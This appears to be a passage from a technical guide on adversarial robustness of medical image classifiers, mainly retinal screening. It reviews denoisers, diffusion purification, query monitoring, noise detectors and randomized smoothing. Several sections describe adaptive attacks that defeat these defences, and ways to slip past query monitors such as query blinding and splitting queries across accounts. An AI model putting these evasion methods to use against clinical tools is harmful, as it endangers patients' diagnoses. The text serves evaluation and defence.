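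A denoiser can also be a neural network that learns to undo attacks. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) computed FGSM and PGD attacks on a surrogate that reads chest X-rays. They trained a denoiser to make the surrogate's raw outputs for each cleaned X-ray match its outputs for the unattacked original. The surrogate's accuracy under attack rose from 8% to 82%. They then put the same denoiser in front of a different classifier, COVID-Net, as a hospital would have to do without the vendor's weights. COVID-Net's accuracy under attack fell from 64% to 33%.

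With the denoiser, COVID-Net's F1-score was 0.00 for Covid-19, 0.00 for pneumonia and 0.50 for healthy lungs. If the three diagnoses are equally common, a classifier that calls every X-ray healthy gets the same scores and an accuracy of 33%. The denoiser therefore seems to have hidden almost all signs of disease. A version trained to match the original pixels instead left accuracy unchanged at 64%.

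Kansal and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean X-rays passed through the denoiser. They also did not design their attacks to account for it, so the 82% may not hold under an adaptive attack. Before relying on any denoiser, a hospital should run a few hundred of its own unaltered photographs of diseased eyes through it and count how many the classifier still flags.

### Rebuilding the photograph with a generative model

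Purification replaces the photograph with a similar one produced by a generative model. The best-known method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model and starts by adding random noise:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The setting a ranges from 0 to 1, with smaller values adding more noise. Enough noise hides the attacker's small changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps and fills in detail based on its training images. A hospital can train such a model on public and local photographs without changing the classifier.

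The noise can also hide small lesions. If the diffusion model learned mostly from healthy eyes, it may fill in healthy retina where there was a microaneurysm. *NADD* (2026) uses the term "purification error" for a rebuilt image that belongs to a different class from the original. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), accuracy on unaltered images falls as the noise increases, while too little noise makes it easier for an attacker to compute gradients. The best noise level for robustness is therefore somewhere in between, and the best level for a clinic also depends on the smallest lesion that has to remain visible.

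DiffPure's designers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on small everyday photographs, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a later evaluation found the gains from such methods to be overestimated. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, had questioned whether the usual white-box attacks, often designed for adversarially trained models, were the most effective against purification. An exact attack needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. *ADBM* (2024) saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and averaged the gradients over DiffPure's random noise. Under this attack, a version with 100 denoising steps had a robust accuracy of 45.83%, against 90.49% on clean images. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for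 Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purification as particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks that compute gradients accurately.

Ignoring the defence when computing gradients defeats JPEG compression but is much less effective against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that these purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so the resulting gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

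The remaining protection seems to come largely from the purifier's randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices and concluded that purifiers had mainly been evading attacks rather than removing perturbations. A hospital that uses a purifier should therefore draw fresh noise for every photograph and keep the random number generator's state secret.

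*TARO* (2026) reports a worse result for two standard diffusion purifiers, whose accuracy fell to 0.0% under an attack that makes smooth, broad changes to an image. Such changes resemble natural variation, so a denoiser tends not to remove them. The attack uses a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual limit on each pixel, so the result belongs with the tests of changes outside ε.

### Nine defences tested again

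In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences that run an optimisation on each image, either to purify the image or to adjust the network. All nine were less robust than reported. The table shows five purifiers, tested on small everyday photographs with attacks that could change each pixel value by at most eight grey levels.

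| How the defence changes the image | Robust accuracy, reported | Robust accuracy, tested again | Same classifier without the defence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times as long |
| Makes the outputs for two variants of the image agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Restores structure that natural images share | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
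| Lowers a detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its own answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |

The classifiers in the last three rows already had some robustness, and two of the defences reduced it. The first two rows are more relevant to a hospital, because an ordinarily trained screening tool probably has almost no robustness to begin with. In those rows, the generative purifier improved robustness substantially, although the improvement was less than half of what its designers had reported. The purifier would also increase the time to classify a photograph from one second, for example, to almost three minutes.

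The defence in the last row can't correct a wrong answer, because it only makes the classifier more confident in whatever answer it already gives. This disrupts attacks that rely on confidence scores, but a label-only attack with 10,000 queries per image succeeded equally often with and without the defence. A hospital that lacks the weights can run the same comparison on its own tool, and should be suspicious of any defence that stops score-based attacks but not label-only ones.

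Croce and colleagues also found that transfer tests can overstate robustness. When AutoAttack fails on a surrogate, it returns the original image by default, so an evaluator who submits its output to the defended model may be submitting mostly clean photographs. Tested this way, one of the other four defences appeared to have a robust accuracy of 60.9%. When the researchers transferred every perturbation, including those that had failed on the surrogate, the figure fell to 52.2%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 53.9%.

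### Monitoring the sequence of queries

A query attack submits hundreds or thousands of versions of one photograph, and a hospital or vendor can look for that pattern without changing any image. This monitoring doesn't affect the diagnostic results, so its only clinical drawbacks are false alarms and the work of investigating them.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. As *Blacklight* (2020) describes it, a neural network turns each incoming image into a short list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. The detector stores these lists and reports an attack if a new one is too close to its nearest stored neighbours.

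Ordinary clinical work also produces similar images. A nurse may upload a photograph again after a network error, or retake a blurred one. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that such harmless similarities cause false alarms when a detector compares only pairs of images. Loosening the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attack queries through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate of such detectors.

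Near-duplicate queries may be easier to detect in retinal screening than in most settings. If two altered versions of a photograph each stay within two grey levels of the original at every pixel, they differ from each other by at most four levels at any pixel. Two real photographs of the same eye usually differ by more, since the eye and the camera move slightly between them. Exact duplicates, such as repeated uploads, give an attacker no new information if the tool always returns the same score for the same image. The monitor could therefore count only images that are nearly but not exactly identical.

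An attacker who knows about the monitor doesn't have to keep queries that close together, because only the final photograph has to stay within ε. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed one such attack themselves, called query blinding. The attacker disguises each query, for example by rotating or shifting the image, and infers from the answers how the tool would classify the undisguised version. *Query Provenance Analysis* describes others that adjust the size and direction of each step so that no two queries fall within the detector's threshold. The evaluator should test a monitor with both kinds of attack and report how many queries they need and how many photographs they still alter successfully. If the monitor raises the number of queries needed from 1,000 to 50,000, it has stopped the insider in the example threat model, even though the attack still works in principle.

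An insider can also evade a monitor by spreading queries over several accounts. If the monitor reports any account that sends 50 similar images, 21 accounts are enough to send 1,000 queries unreported. Comparing images across all accounts prevents this, but only at monitored sites. The monitor can't detect queries that an attacker sends to a separate copy of the product, and an outsider who submits a single transferred image produces no series of similar queries to detect.

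### Detecting an altered photograph

Many detectors look for a side effect of common attacks. One popular idea is that a little random noise changes the classifier's answer more for an adversarial image than for an ordinary one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested two detectors based on this idea.

The first detector compares the classifier's raw outputs before and after adding noise. In its designers' tests, it caught 71.4% of attacks at a limit of eight grey levels. The adaptive attack picks an unaltered image from another class and changes the target image until its raw outputs match. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

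The second detector adds a test that counts the steps an attack would need to change the classifier's answer, and reports any image that needs too many. It works only if no adversarial image is both steady under noise and close to the decision boundary. The attack on this detector first creates an adversarial image that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, then blends it with the original and searches for a mixture that passes both tests. It lowered accuracy on small everyday photographs to 0% without a single detection.

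### The October 2026 detector for radiology

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same idea for medical images. Their detector needs no training. It submits the image once as it is and eight times with random noise, takes the median change in the classifier's output, and reports an attack if the change is too large. The output is a probability of disease between 0 and 1. The standard threshold is

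θ = 2 × standard deviation of the changes for clean images

A hospital could add this defence to any tool that returns a score, though it requires nine queries per photograph. The researchers chose noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 7.7 grey levels, after comparing five noise levels on the test images. The table gives the share of attacked images detected and the share of clean images wrongly flagged as attacked, averaged over FGSM, PGD and two other attacks.

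| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1%, 2.5% | 97.9%, 2.2% | 93.0%, 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3%, 3.7% | 98.1%, 1.8% | 93.7%, 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2%, 4.0% | 94.1%, 2.2% | 89.0%, 2.3% |

On average, the detector flags 94.8% of altered images and 3.0% of unaltered ones. For retinal photographs, the rates are about 92% and 3.7%. If a programme screened 10,000 people with one photograph each and someone had altered 100 of the photographs, the detector would flag about 92 of the altered photographs and 366 of the unaltered ones. About four out of five alarms would be false, and all of them would be false if no one had altered any photographs.

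These rates leave out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, and attacks that failed. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable because they do no harm. But a clinic can't leave out the images that its tool misclassifies, and these are often borderline cases, where noise can easily shift the score. For one chest X-ray model, the researchers also report results for all 624 test images, including failed attacks. With a threshold chosen by hand, the detector caught 86.1% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones.

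The attacks were also the kind that this detector is best at catching. Each iterative attack stopped as soon as the classifier's output changed, which leaves the image just beyond the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can push it back. Suppose a diseased eye has a raw score of −0.1 after the attack, which corresponds to a 0.48 probability of disease. If noise returns the score to 3, the probability rises to 0.95, and the detector measures a change of 0.47. Now suppose the attack continues until the raw score is −12. Even if noise raises the score to −6, the probability rises only from 0.00001 to 0.002, so the detector measures almost no change and the tool still classifies the eye as healthy. Running PGD for longer might therefore defeat the detector without any new method.

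Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska nevertheless claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as one of the method's strengths, though they did not try to craft one. They argue that an attack resistant to noise is difficult to create because noise of this size swamps the perturbation. The noise does swamp it visually, but the classifier adds up the effects of all the pixels. In a simple linear model with 150,528 pixel values of equal influence, a perturbation of 0.01 that pushes every value in the damaging direction moves the score about 130 times as far as random noise of 0.03 typically does, because the random changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are more complicated, and the detection rates show that noise did reverse many of these attacks, but their argument does not rule out a perturbation designed to survive the noise.

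Croce and colleagues dealt with a similar claim. The designers of one of their nine defences had argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to calculate. An approximate gradient was enough to lower its robust accuracy from 34.5% to 5.6%. The noise detector should be easier to attack, because adding noise doesn't hide the gradient at all. For a diseased eye, the attacker can minimise

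average over noise η of p(x + δ + η), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where p is the classifier's probability of disease. If the average falls close to zero, the score without noise will probably be close to zero too, and the difference between them will be too small to report.

To support the claim, the researchers or an independent evaluator would need to:

1. Fix the noise level and threshold on one set of patients and measure false alarms on another, including patients whom the classifier misdiagnoses.
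2. Give the attacker the weights, the noise level and the threshold, but not the random draws.
3. Run PGD to its full number of steps, then the averaged attack above, then the two attacks that defeated the earlier noise detectors.
4. Count an attack as successful if the classifier is wrong and the detector stays silent, and report this share for several values of ε.

If all of these attacks failed, the detector would deserve much more trust, but only a proof covering every permitted change could show that no attack exists.

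### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can provide such a proof if the hospital uses it to make the diagnosis rather than to detect tampering. In randomized smoothing, the tool classifies many copies of a photograph, each with fresh noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and the hospital uses the majority result. Let p be the probability that the tool flags a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier flags the patient if p is above one half.

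Suppose an attacker changes the photograph by δ, whose Euclidean length is r = √(Σ δᵢ²). The hospital wants to know how far p can fall, but p is all it knows about the tool, so it has to assume the most fragile tool with that p. The change makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, and the copies that gain the most are those whose noise points furthest in the direction of δ. The most fragile tool fails to flag exactly these copies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, no other tool with the same p could do worse.

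This tool flags a copy whenever the noise along δ is below some cut-off c, so only one dimension matters. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Before the attack,

Φ(c/σ) = p, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The attack moves every copy a distance r towards the cut-off, so the probability of a flag becomes

Φ((c − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than

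R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

No change shorter than R can remove the flag, regardless of the attacker's method or knowledge. If σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p is at least 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 1.28 and R is at least 0.32.

This is a very small allowance for an attacker who may change every pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing them all by the same amount t gives a Euclidean length of t × √150,528, or about 388t, so t can be at most 0.32/388 = 0.0008, which is about 0.2 grey levels. Changing every value by two levels, as the example threat model allows, gives a length of 3.0, more than nine times R. The guarantee is more useful against local changes, since it covers a change of two levels within a patch of 23 by 23 pixels, or a change of 81 levels to a single value.

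The hospital has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. If the tool flags all n copies, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. The table shows the resulting guarantee for σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies, all flagged | p is at least | R | Grey levels, if every value changes | Time at one query per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.25 | Under 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 17 minutes |
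| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 28 hours |

Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies doesn't guarantee that the result withstands a change of one grey level at every pixel. Raising σ would increase R, but σ = 0.25 already means noise of 64 grey levels, and the microaneurysm in the earlier example was only 45 levels darker than its surroundings.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier's majority vote, not the original tool's answer to a single photograph, so a hospital that certifies the vote but acts on the tool's ordinary result has no protection. It also covers only whether the answer stays the same under small changes, not whether the answer is correct. If the majority misses a patient's disease, that wrong answer can still be certified. A robustness report should therefore give the share of diseased eyes that the smoothed classifier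 both flags and certifies at a stated radius, alongside its ordinary sensitivity and specificity.

Smoothing needs only labels, so in principle it works with a tool like IDx-DR, but such a tool would probably reject most of the noisy copies as "not analysable". The hospital would have to decide in advance how rejections count in the vote. Counting them as unflagged gives a valid but weaker guarantee that the tool will still detect the disease.

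### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

A tool trained on clean photographs is likely to perform poorly on images with this much noise. The hospital can't retrain the tool, but it can use denoised smoothing. It adds the noise to each copy, removes as much of it as possible with a denoiser, and submits the result to the tool.

The derivation of R requires no assumptions about the tool, so it also holds when the tool is the denoiser and the classifier together. A bad denoiser can lower p, and therefore R and the accuracy of the vote, but it can't make the guarantee false. Ordinary denoising defences have no such guarantee because they depend on the denoiser removing the attack.

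The hospital can train the denoiser on public retinal photographs with added noise of the chosen σ, or use a diffusion model as the denoiser. If the vendor provides gradients, the hospital can also train the denoiser so that the tool gives the same answer for the cleaned copy as for the original. COVID-Net's results suggest that doing this with only a surrogate's outputs is risky. The denoiser can't recover a lesion that the noise has completely hidden. It may replace the lesion with healthy retina in most copies, and the vote will then give the wrong answer with high confidence.

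The hospital could compare a few values of σ on unaltered photographs before computing any certificates. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% at σ = 0.25 (invented figures), the defence causes 20 more missed cases per 100 patients with the disease, even without an attack. At σ = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, sensitivity would probably fall less, but p = 0.9 would give an R of only 0.06.

### Random corruption instead of an attacker

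Probabilistic robustness, a different measure, is also based on classifying many randomly altered copies of an image. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (July 2026), Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao defined it as the probability that a classifier stays correct when an image is randomly changed within a given limit. They argue that this is more relevant to clinical use than the worst case, because cameras go out of focus and equipment ages.

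One study tested two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on bowel tissue images with nine tissue types. ResNet-18 correctly classified 90.68% of clean images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% for changes in colour saturation, 62.84% and 76.83% for two kinds of brightness change, and 40.20% for motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images, but its probabilistic robustness was not consistently higher. A hospital could use such results to decide how strictly to check focus and lighting.

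Smoothing and probabilistic robustness both start from the share of randomly altered copies that a tool classifies correctly. Smoothing changes how the hospital reaches the diagnosis, and it uses noise with a known bell curve to derive a radius within which no change can alter the result. Probabilistic robustness describes how the original tool performs under the chosen kind of corruption and gives no such radius. If one random change in 10,000 causes an error, the tool scores 99.99%, but an attacker who finds that change still succeeds. Bortsova and colleagues' retinal models, for example, coped well with shuffled noise but failed against the same noise unshuffled.
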